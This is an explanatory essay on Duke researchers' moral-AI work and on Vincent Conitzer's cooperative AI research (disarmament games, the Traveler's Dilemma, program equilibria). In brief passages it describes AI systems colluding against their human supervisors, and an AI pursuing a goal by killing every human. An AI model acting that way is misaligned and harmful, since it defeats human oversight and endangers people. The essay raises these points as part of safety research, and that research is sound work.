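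General chatbots have meanwhile become moral advisers without any of the Duke safeguards. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that people can rate a model's moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. It also warns that training mainly on English texts can skew models towards the values of rich Western societies. It is less clear whether such advice changes people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people distrust algorithms on moral questions and are often unmoved by reasoning without emotion. It also examined whether a model's moral influence lasts for weeks and extends to real decisions. If it does, the loss of independent judgement is a more serious danger than Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allowed, and it matters a great deal whose values the adviser has.

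### The book

Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and Schaich Borg (2024) took the proposal to general readers in *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, which Penguin published in February 2024, with a paperback in November 2025. According to the publisher's description, the book's main claim is that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they reflect carefully on the values they want it to have.

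The book introduces AI, then covers safety, privacy, algorithmic bias, responsibility for the actions of self-driving cars, ways to build human morality into AI, and what organisations should do. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, reviewed it chapter by chapter.

*Moral AI* presents extreme risk as a subject on which experts disagree. It quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", along with the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that worrying about "evil" AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reviewers thought the book's view of an apocalypse slightly calmer than their own. The book also gives a long list of nearer dangers, including mistakes by AI tools, people's excessive trust in them, phishing, deepfakes and false information. It predicts that AI development will continue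 at great speed whether or not it threatens humanity, because scientists enjoy discovery, companies want profits, and the United States and China each fear losing a race.

The quotations from Hawking and Ng do not mention that a capable system with the wrong goal could do harm without malice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had given an example in 2021, citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI instructed to minimise suffering and death in the long run might kill every human, because nobody would then be left to suffer or die. They use the example to argue against programming a machine with a single consequentialist principle, but do not ask how anyone could stop a machine that already had such a goal.

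The chapter on moral machines follows the reasoning of the 2021 paper. The authors find Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics inadequate and argue that rules need endless exceptions and often conflict. For example, a judge may be unable to keep a dangerous defendant in jail without harming the defendant's innocent family. Learning from examples also has problems, such as missing data, verdicts without reasons, and people who find each other's moral views reprehensible. The authors again recommend combining rules with learning from examples, and again use kidney allocation to show how.

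Ethics Unwrapped strongly recommended the book as accessible and thorough, and singled out its last two chapters for praise. Its main reservation was that the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility, though well done, discuss topics that others had already covered. The *Journal of Human Values* published a five-page *Book review* (2026) in its May issue.

### From ethics papers to company practice

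Schaich Borg is also interested in the gap between published research on ethical AI and what companies do. In the last chapter of *Moral AI*, which addresses this gap, she and her co-authors discuss how to get companies to take codes of ethics seriously and how to change the start-up culture of failing fast and often, at least where morality is at stake. They want companies to train engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers, marketers and executives to think about moral AI as a system.

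Training so many different people makes sense because harm can arise when work passes from one employee to another. An engineer may build a fair tool for sorting medical appointments, and a marketer may then sell it for an untested purpose. Such training has the same weakness as IBM's focal points, because the employees still answer to managers who want to release the product. If competition drives AI companies as hard as the authors believe, training will help most with harms that cost little to prevent.

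In slides she prepared after the book came out, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg warns that technical tools are not enough to ensure that people use AI ethically. She also presents a more personal version of the adviser, a "moral GPS". Users would build and correct a model of their own moral views while they were calm and had time to think. Later, under pressure, they could ask the model what their rested and thoughtful selves would consider right. She expects users to discover views they didn't know they had, because they could read the model and argue with it. Her team was still developing the tool, and wanted to extend the approach from kidneys to other scarce medical resources, job applications and promotions.

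This version lets the user control the corrections, which makes the advice easier to trust. But a readable model may still not reason as its user does. Keswani and colleagues make this point about the simple models in their field, which leave out the back-and-forth people use to justify decisions to each other. It is also debatable whether a person's calm judgement should always override their judgement in the moment. Fatigue distorts judgement, but a doctor who changes her mind after meeting a frightened patient may have learned something she missed at her desk.

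### OpenAI's grant

In December 2024, the press reported that OpenAI was giving Duke University $1 million for research on AI and morality. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) presented the grant as new, but Duke's own record, *Making Moral AI*, gives a start date of July 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two accounts also differ on other points.

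| | Duke's record | eWeek | heise online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI LP | OpenAI | OpenAI's non-profit |
| Title | Making Moral AI | Making Moral AI | Research AI Morality |
| Amount | none given | $1 million | $1 million |
| Term | July 2022 to June 2026 | none given | three years, ending in 2025 |
| Type | research grant | research grant | professorship |

Duke's record is the best evidence for the dates and type of award. A three-year grant from July 2022 would have ended in mid-2025. OpenAI and Duke may have added a year later, which would reconcile the two terms, but this is a guess. *Predicting moral decisions*, from heise online, describes "Research AI Morality" as part of a larger grant, which may explain the second title.

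According to a Duke press release quoted by eWeek, the researchers were to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgements when morally relevant features conflict "in medicine, law, and business". Sinnott-Armstrong was principal investigator, with Schaich Borg as co-investigator. Neither eWeek nor heise online quotes anyone at OpenAI on why the company wanted the research. Sinnott-Armstrong said he was not allowed to talk about the work, according to heise online, which relied partly on TechCrunch.

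The work later became public in three studies that acknowledge OpenAI's support: the 2024 stability study, the March 2025 interview study and the November 2025 study of changing answers. The two 2025 papers list funding from OpenAI and Duke without naming a grant, but the dates, people and subject all match "Making Moral AI". All three studies concern kidneys, so they cover the medical part of the stated aim but not law or business. Their findings are at least as much about why moral judgements are hard to predict as about how to predict them.

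In the November paper, Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors and sits on an AI advisory panel for Grow Therapy. He also belongs to a team that Duke University funded through a separate partnership with OpenAI. The team is building a voice-based system to help researchers from different disciplines understand each other, a project that has little to do with moral judgement or alignment.

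### How close the adviser came to alignment research

OpenAI's grant clearly ties Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong to a company that employs alignment researchers, but it is little evidence of the other three signs. They were already pursuing the same aim with Templeton's money four years earlier, so OpenAI did not have to redirect them. None of the three kidney studies shows that OpenAI used the findings to train a model.

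The problem they study is closer to alignment than the source of the money alone would suggest. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's corrected judgements resemble that idea but are more modest and testable, though in both proposals it is hard to check a judgement that nobody has made. Yudkowsky's AI would act on its answer, so a mistake could be catastrophic, while the Duke adviser would only give its answer to a doctor, who could ignore it. That makes the adviser much safer, but also less relevant to the problem of controlling a powerful AI.

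The co-authors come mostly from machine ethics and the study of human morality. In *Computational ethics*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tried to define a common field for such work. The paper's 20 authors include Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics. Awad and Levine also worked with Francesca Rossi on when people think a rule may be broken, so the paper is another link between the Duke and Padova circles.

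Use by alignment researchers is the weakest of the four signs. Published responses to the book came from ethics teachers and a journal on human values, and the debate about AI advisers has mostly been in bioethics. The kidney data are more likely to reach alignment researchers, who can use a finding about unstable answers whether or not they want a machine to give moral advice.

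## Conitzer's turn to cooperation between AI agents, 2017 to 2023

Vincent Conitzer stayed with the Duke group's kidney studies and co-wrote *Moral AI*, but from 2017 more of his own research concerned how AI systems that serve different people interact. Researchers now call this field cooperative AI. It studies how to get AI agents with different goals to reach outcomes that are good for all of them. A model of what people consider right is of limited help here, because the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what the others choose.

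### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Conitzer uses the following payoffs, with yours first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more by defecting. The other player is in the same position, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all would be better off if all cooperated.

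Game theorists call mutual defection an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could defect and get 4 instead of 3. Some games have no equilibrium if each player must settle on a single action. The mathematician John Nash proved that there is always one if players may use "mixed" strategies, which choose among actions with set probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains. Self-interested players may end up in an equilibrium they don't like.

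### Roots older than the grant

Conitzer had been looking for ways out of bad equilibria since well before 2015. In *An Ethical Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*, Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) tried a moral approach, a procedure that makes a player in the trust game want to repay whoever trusted him. The Duke team continued this work under the Future of Life Institute's grant. Kumar reports that by September 2016 the team had defined an ethical solution concept, outlined a proof from axioms to justify it and designed a fast approximate algorithm. The team was also building software for people in different places to play variants of the trust game online. When Conitzer set out his programme for AI agents in 2023, he mentioned the 2008 procedure only in a footnote, as one reason why people might cooperate.

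Conitzer's turn to cooperation also grew out of his work in philosophy. In 2015 he published a paper in the journal *Synthese* on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice during an experiment and can't remember whether she has woken before. He used the problem to argue against evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. He described a series of bets that an agent following the theory seems bound to accept one by one, but that together guarantee a loss. A program may regularly be in Beauty's position if somebody copies or resets it.

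The third source of this work was Conitzer's research on commitment. Since 2006, he and Tuomas Sandholm, his doctoral adviser, had studied how a player can gain by committing to a strategy in advance, and other researchers used such methods to schedule security patrols. In this research, one player commits and the other responds. Conitzer next let both players commit, in turns.

### Disarmament games

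In *Disarmament Games* (2017), Deng and Conitzer considered players who take turns giving up some of their options before the game starts. This seems odd, since having more options usually does no harm, but it may induce the other player to give something up too. Yuan Deng was also an author of the team's 2017 paper on moral decision making.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma this fails. If you give up defecting, the other player has no reason to follow, because he can now defect and get 4. But suppose each player has a third option, "painful", which is bad for both. If one player chooses it, both get 0.5 when the other defects, a cooperating opponent gets 0.1 while the player who chose it gets nothing, and both get nothing if they both choose it. Defecting is still best whatever the other does, so without disarmament both get 1. Disarmament now works in two steps:

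1. The first player gives up defecting. If the game started at this point, the second player would defect, and the first would answer with the painful option because it gives her 0.5 instead of 0. Both would get 0.5.
2. The second player can see this, so he gives up defecting too. Cooperating is now the best option for both, and they get 3 each.

The painful option makes cooperation possible even though nobody uses it, because the second player would keep his option to defect if the first could not retaliate.

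Deng and Conitzer then let players limit how likely they are to defect, rather than rule it out. The players take turns lowering their limits, and after each turn a coin toss decides whether they stop and play. The coin keeps them from knowing which reduction will be the last. If they knew, the player due to make it would refuse, so the player before would refuse too, and so on back to the first. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fair coin, the plan is stable if each player cuts the limit by no more than a third at a time. A fair coin usually ends the process early, while there is still a lot of defection. The less likely the coin is to stop the process, the closer both players come to the full payoff of 3.

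They proved a general version of this result. A player's security level is the payoff that player can guarantee whatever the other does. If some combination of strategies gives both players more than their security levels, gradual disarmament can reach an equilibrium that is at least as good for both. Without gradual limits, deciding whether disarmament can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large games, and most experts doubt one exists.

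Countries disarm by giving up weapons, each of which figures in many strategies, rather than by giving up strategies one at a time. Deng and Conitzer (2018) changed the model to reflect this in *Disarmament Games with Resources*. In one example, both players have two weapons. Using *x* adds 1 to the user's payoff and takes 2 from the opponent's, while using *y* only takes 2 from the opponent's. Without disarmament, both use *x* and end with −1. With disarmament, player 0 scraps *x*, player 1 scraps both weapons, and then player 0 scraps *y*, so both end with 0. Player 1 goes along because player 0 still holds *y* and can use it without lowering her own payoff, which would leave player 1 with −1 at best.

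If the players have only *x*, neither will scrap it outright, but they can take turns halving their stocks. If player 1 stopped after player 0's first cut, he would get 0, the same as under complete disarmament, so he gains nothing by stopping. Deng and Conitzer showed that gradual cuts work for any number of players when resources are divisible, again provided that everyone ends above their security level.

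These strong results hold in an idealised world where everybody sees every cut and nobody can rearm. Deng and Conitzer named imperfect observation and rearmament as problems for later research, and these are the hard part of real arms control. Software may be easier in one respect, because a programmer can delete an option from an agent's code and let others inspect it. But the others must also be sure that the code they inspected is the code running, and that the owner won't restore the old version.

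Both papers acknowledge funding from the Future of Life Institute, the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and a Guggenheim fellowship. Their motivating examples are weapons and company patents rather than moral judgement or dangerous AI, and they continued work that Conitzer had begun nine years before the grant. This fits Open Philanthropy's worry that some grant holders would do the same research they would have done anyway. But the work later became part of a research programme on AI safety, which fits the more hopeful view that funders should support good researchers and wait. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied disarmament as one of three kinds of promise whose breach other players can detect by watching the game.

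### Designing an agent's preferences, identity and beliefs

In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) connected these interests to AI. Economists and AI researchers usually take an agent's identity, goals and way of forming beliefs as given. The rules of chess determine these for a chess program. For systems used outside the laboratory, someone has to choose them, and an objective that looks natural may do harm. For example, a social media company that shows people whatever gets the most positive feedback may polarise society.

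On preferences, Conitzer started from the Duke and Padova idea of combining many people's values by social choice. To avoid making people rank every option, he suggested asking them for trade-offs, such as how many patients of one type are worth as much as a given number of another. A person's trade-offs should be consistent. If one unit of A is worth 2 of B, and one of B is worth 2 of C, then one of A should be worth 4 of C. A group's combined trade-offs can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people value A at 1, 2 and 3 units of B, and B at 3, 1 and 2 units of C. To be consistent, they must value A at 3, 2 and 6 units of C. The median values are then 2 units of B for A, 2 units of C for B, and 3 units of C for A, but the first two medians imply that A is worth 4 units of C. Conitzer and other colleagues had already developed a framework for combining trade-offs,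 though it assumes that values add up, which many moral theories deny.

The part on identity was newer. A self-driving car gets its software from the manufacturer and may learn from the data of every other car of the same make, so it is unclear whether each car contains an agent or the whole fleet is one. Conitzer treated this as a decision for designers. Owners may expect a car to put their safety first, and other researchers had argued that people would avoid cars that did not. "Selfish" cars might then save more lives overall, because more people would buy the safer technology. Designers can also draw the boundary between agents differently for different purposes, for example by having cars decide selfishly but share all their data. Similarly, if a company wipes a system's memory whenever it starts to serve a new user, it may make sense to think of the result as several agents.

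Conitzer then asked how such agents should decide. For example, two self-driving cars of the same make might meet, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends driving aggressively. But the cars run the same algorithm, so they will make the same choice. Conitzer thought there was something right in the idea that each should therefore drive defensively, though he had argued against evidential decision theory four years earlier.

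Alignment researchers were already working on this subject. Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher, and Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that employed Benja Fallenstein in 2015, had defended functional decision theory, under which agents should take such logical connections into account. After Levinstein spoke at Duke, Conitzer discussed the theory with both men by e-mail and arrived at an objection. In his example, a being that predicts you perfectly will pay you $100 if it believes that you would otherwise do something disastrous for everybody. You learn of the offer only after the being has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, the theory implies that you should cause the disaster anyway, which he found unacceptable.

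A defender can reply that the case is close to impossible. If the being predicts perfectly, it pays everyone who would carry out the threat, so no such person is ever refused. But real predictors make mistakes, and then an agent that follows the theory might cause a disaster without gaining anything. Few people would want to build such an agent, whatever its theoretical merits.

Conitzer kept some distance from the researchers who worried about superintelligence. He called their questions "intriguing thought experiments" and said that most of their proposals were too high-level to evaluate. He thought better of concrete proposals, such as a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others on machines that must pursue an objective nobody has given them directly. The National Science Foundation supported his own agenda. According to the award abstract, which Grantome reproduces,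 AI researchers have to help choose a system's objectives because they understand how it works, and a customer can't simply "fill in these blanks". Conitzer was also the programme chair for AI and computer science at the 2019 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), according to its programme.

### FOCAL and its funders

In the autumn of 2022, Conitzer moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon University, where he had finished his doctorate in 2006. With the move, the agenda got its own laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which was to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. He kept his part-time post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

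According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation's first major grant was $500,000 to FOCAL, which was also to receive $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Together these gifts were more than 17 times what the Future of Life Institute had given the Duke team in 2015.

Both funders are concerned about how AI systems will behave toward one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a London charity that supports research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. Its list of grants describes FOCAL's purpose as understanding how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure" between AI systems. By December 2024 the foundation had also funded a contest in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, a study of how language models negotiate and deceive, and research at Harvard on aligning one system with a whole group of people. The Center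 for Emerging Risk Research, based in Basel, later changed its name to Polaris Ventures. It expected AI to play a growing role in society over the coming decades and wanted cooperative intelligence to be part of it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*.

Catastrophe of this kind can happen even if every machine obeys. For example, two states' defence systems might each follow orders perfectly and still escalate a crisis that neither state wanted. Most alignment research deals with the relation between one system and its makers, so these funders were paying for work on a related problem. They were still much closer to alignment research than the National Science Foundation was, because they gave out of worry about advanced AI.

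Conitzer's co-authors had changed as well. Caspar Oesterheld, who joined him at FOCAL, had been writing about how programs could cooperate since before the lab existed. Their paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* is about people who let representatives, such as AI systems, play a game for them. Suppose two companies send AI negotiators that may carry out damaging threats if the talks fail. The companies might agree beforehand to have both negotiators treat some harmless penalty exactly as they would have treated the real damage. If the negotiators then bargain just as before, a breakdown does less harm and nobody is worse off, but someone must verify that the instructions really leave the bargaining unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how conflict between advanced AI systems might cause great harm, hosts the paper on its website. A shorter version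 appeared in 2021. That year the two men also wrote a paper on learning and decision theory with Abram Demski, an alignment researcher at MIRI.

### How nearly aligned agents reach the worst result

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) presents the lab's programme as part of AI safety. It begins with the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and traders using fast algorithms played a major part. It then addresses the objection that game theory would be unnecessary if every AI system had the right goals.

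They answer with an example in which two AI agents together provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so if one agent chooses 7 and the other 4, the quality is 4. People care only about this quality. Each agent's payoff is this quality plus a bonus, which is 4 if its choice is the lower one and 2 if the choices are equal.

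If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 reduces the quality to 6 but collects the whole bonus, so it gets 10, and the other gets 6. The same temptation exists at every level:

| Both choose | Each gets | An agent that goes one lower gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
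| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible | not possible |

Once the first agent has dropped to 6, the second does best by choosing 5, then the first does best by choosing 4, and so on down to 0. The undercutting stops there because an agent that went back up to 1 would leave the quality at 0 and lose its half of the bonus. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. The agents end with 2 each instead of 9, and people get the worst possible service.

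Economists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma. Kaushik Basu introduced it in 1994 with a story about two travellers who claim compensation from an airline that has smashed their identical antiques. Conitzer and Oesterheld offer a second reading of their version, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the groups' interests conflict slightly. Aligning each agent with its own users would not help in that case, because the conflict is between the users.

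### How far the example generalises

Most people would not call two agents nearly perfectly aligned when the bonus is 4 on a scale of 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld correctly note in a footnote that adding more quality levels can bring the agents as close to perfect alignment as one likes. With levels from 0 to 7,000 and the same bonus of 4, the bonus is less than 0.06% of the scale, yet an agent still gains 1 point from each cut and the agents still end at 0.

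An agent that goes just below a matching choice gives up one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so going lower pays only if half the bonus is larger than the step. Suppose the bonus in the original game were 1. Two agents at 7 would get 7.5 each, and one that dropped to 6 would get only 7, so neither would move. Every matching pair of choices would be an equilibrium, including 0 and 0, so the agents would still need some way to settle on the good one.

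The example also depends on a sudden jump in reward, since an agent gets the full bonus however slightly it undercuts the other. If it instead got a tenth of a point for every point by which it was lower, cutting by one point would lose it 1 point and gain it only 0.1, so it would have no reason to cut. Near alignment is therefore much safer where rewards change gradually. Rewards in competition often jump, though, as when the lowest bid wins the whole contract or a slightly faster trader gets the deal.

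Conitzer and Oesterheld say that common learning algorithms would also converge on the worst result if they consider only their own agent's payoff. They report no experiment on this game, though they cite experiments on other games in which standard algorithms learned to defect under repeated play. An engineer who controlled both agents could remove the bonus, but that isn't possible when the agents belong to rival companies, the situation the lab was set up to study. The example shows that good goals in each agent are not always enough, but it doesn't show how often real systems will face incentives like these.

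### Some ways out, and their limits

The best-known remedy is to repeat the game. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total, and defecting is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is stable when γ is at least 1/3, so the players need to care only modestly about the future.

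Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that this is enough. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also creates a vast number of equilibria, and if each player aims for the one that suits it best, the result may be bad for everyone. Cooperation can also be fragile. In 2015 Conitzer and his colleague Catherine Moon modelled players on a social network who learn from their neighbours about defections. As conditions gradually worsened, the group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everybody to nobody.

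Their second remedy is disarmament, which gradually limits an agent's behaviour and which they think suits software better than people. The other remedies involve situations that are harder to imagine among humans, where agents are copies of each other, read each other's code, or can't tell whether they are in a simulation.

They also warn that cooperation between AI agents is sometimes dangerous. Pricing algorithms that cooperate form a cartel, and some proposals for AI safety, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, depend on the systems competing. Researchers who learn how to make agents cooperate will also learn something about how to prevent cooperation, but a technique that works too well could help AI systems collude against their human supervisors.

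Conitzer still connected this work to machine ethics. The slides for *Social Choice for Moral AI* (Conitzer, 2023) list the 2019 and 2023 papers beside a cartoon in which one self-driving car threatens to tailgate another until its passenger pulls over. Both cars may be acting in their owners' interests.

### What Conitzer has said about AI risk

In 2016, according to Kumar, Conitzer told an interviewer that rogue AI bent on wiping out humanity was not a viable threat and would not be for "a long, long time". That wording is the journalist's, and Conitzer's own words in the same article are more careful. He thought that a "true AI", as flexible as a person, was still far away, but added that to computer scientists this might mean "just on the order of decades", and that it made sense to think ahead. He said his team's work did not require superintelligent AI.

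Conitzer later explained why he cares about AI existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, an undated profile that must date from 2022 or later because it already describes him as director of FOCAL. He says that AI systems will increasingly interact "with little or no potential for human mediation". If each stubbornly pursues its own objectives, the outcome may be far worse for every party than if they had cooperated. One of his examples is the Traveler's Dilemma. He thinks the ways AI agents can differ from people may offer a remedy.

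The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Conitzer never said in 2016 that advanced AI would be harmless, and he does not say in the profile that a rogue system is likely to destroy humanity, or when. He told Carnegie Mellon in 2022 that there were still few situations in which independent AI systems interact, and that his worry was about the future. His view of what his own subject includes changed more clearly. In 2016 existential risk was outside his project, and in 2019 he treated it as the subject of a community whose proposals he found hard to evaluate. In the profile he presents his own research as a contribution to that subject. The question he was answering invited that connection, so his wording is weaker evidence of a change of mind than his move to Pittsburgh to run the lab.

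## Cooperation between copies, simulated agents and language models, 2019 to 2026

Research at FOCAL starts from things people can do to software but not to each other, such as copying an AI agent, publishing its code, or running it in a sandbox to see how it will behave. Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, the lab's assistant director, have studied how each of these could let selfish agents cooperate in a social dilemma. Most of this work is mathematics about idealised agents, but by 2026 the lab was also testing language models.

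### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each run by an AI with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and gets nothing from cleaning the other town's. If both clean streets, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each benefits from the whole $20,000 and gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean streets.

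If the funds publish their code, perhaps because donors demand transparency, game theorists can model the situation as a program game, in which each owner submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. In a program equilibrium, no owner gains by switching to a different program. In the simplest cooperative example, which several researchers found independently from the 1980s on, each program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects.

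In Conitzer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets nothing, while mutual defection gives each player 1. If both owners submit the copy program, they get 3 each. An owner who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

But the programs must match character by character. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), Oesterheld explains that one extra space would make the two programs defect on each other. So would writing the rule in one program as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though it means the same thing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python. Owners who can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text, but the two funds' programs would probably need different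 code for their different causes.

Programs of this kind can also support lopsided bargains. One owner could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other owner's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. The first owner then gets 3.4 on average and the second 1.8. The second owner has no reason to switch, because any other program would get at most 1. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine how the owners will share the benefit.

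### Proving or simulating what the other will do

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, they keep running each other and neither finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids the loop with logic. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although the rule looks just as circular, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would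 be true. The programs can prove this conditional statement, so by the theorem they can prove P, and both cooperate. Extra spaces in a program's code don't prevent cooperation, because they don't change what can be proved about the program. The original version searches for proofs without any limit, but Andrew Critch later showed that proofs of limited length are enough.

This line of work came from alignment researchers. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, who both co-wrote the 2014 paper, each received a Future of Life Institute alignment grant in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, another co-author, wrote on LessWrong that the paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. When FOCAL took up program equilibrium, alignment researchers had been working on the problem for almost ten years. This history is better evidence of contact with alignment research than a shared funder is.

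Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a much simpler solution. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Suppose ε is 1% and both owners submit this program. Each simulated program has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain of simulations ends after about 100 programs on average. Each earlier program in the chain copies that answer, so both submitted programs cooperate and each owner gets 3.

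An owner who submits a program that always defects does much worse. The other program cooperates 1% of the time by chance, which gives the defector 4, and copies the defection 99% of the time, which gives it 1. The average is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03. A program that cooperates half the time gets about 2.02, and more cooperation earns more, up to 3. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds for any ε below two thirds. A small ε limits how much the program loses against a defector. With ε at 1%, it averages 0.99 against a defector, where always defecting would get 1. However, a smaller ε also makes the chain of simulations longer.

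The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs in the same way. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains that his program and the proof-based one cooperate with each other, and that this too is an equilibrium. Two teams could therefore achieve cooperation even if they had quite different ideas about how to build a cooperative program.

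The program is harder to extend to three players. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote with Emery Cooper, it can't run more than one simulation without risking an endless process. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the simulations would tend to multiply faster than the 1% chance could stop them. The program also always cooperates with one that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely get 4 by defecting.

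Robustness remains an informal idea. Oesterheld told AXRP that a game theorist found it strange that nobody in this field had defined robustness. People agree that a harmless change to a program shouldn't destroy cooperation, but it is less clear how a program should treat an opponent that defects 5% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to present AI systems. Hardly anyone can prove useful facts about what a large neural network will do, so the proof-based programs are best understood as a metaphor for agents with good reason to trust each other. Simulation needs only a working copy, but companies guard their models closely. Oesterheld notes that trading firms, whose algorithms already compete with each other, have little reason to show a rival how theirs work. He sees a closer parallel in governments, because others can predict their actions from their constitutions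 and published policies. Designers may also have to supply the cooperative programs themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection even in program games.

### Copies that can't tell which copy they are

An agent may also meet a copy of itself without reading any code, for instance when two people delegate a negotiation to the same model. Causal decision theory recommends defecting here, as it does for two self-driving cars of the same make. With the payoffs above, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating whenever the chance that both copies choose the same action is more than two thirds. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the long philosophical debate between these theories gives engineers little help in building an agent that follows either one. Researchers have only begun to work out which learning methods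 lead to which behaviour.

Copies raise a further problem, because an agent may not know which copy it is, or when and where it is running. Philosophers call beliefs about such questions self-locating beliefs. Conitzer and Oesterheld adapt the Sleeping Beauty problem to a car driven by a human, with an AI that turns on and takes control only in an emergency and doesn't remember earlier ones. Half of all drivers are good and will have one emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and will have two. Each time the AI turns on, it has to estimate how likely it is that its driver is good.

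"Halfers" answer 1/2 because half of all drivers are good and the AI was certain to wake at least once with either kind, so it learns nothing new from waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because 100 cars will produce 50 awakenings with good drivers and 100 with bad ones, so a third of awakenings involve a good driver.

One might hope to settle the question by checking which answer leads to better decisions. Suppose the AI can hand control straight back to the driver. With a good driver this brings a benefit of *x*, and with a bad driver it does damage of 1 each time. A car that always hands back control gains *x* half the time and loses 2 half the time, so the policy is worthwhile only if *x* is more than 2. The AI's answer depends on its decision theory as well as its belief:

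| Belief that the driver is good | Decision theory | Hands back control if *x* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | causal | 2 |
| 1/2 | evidential | 2 |
| 1/2 | causal | 1 |
| 1/3 | evidential | 4 |

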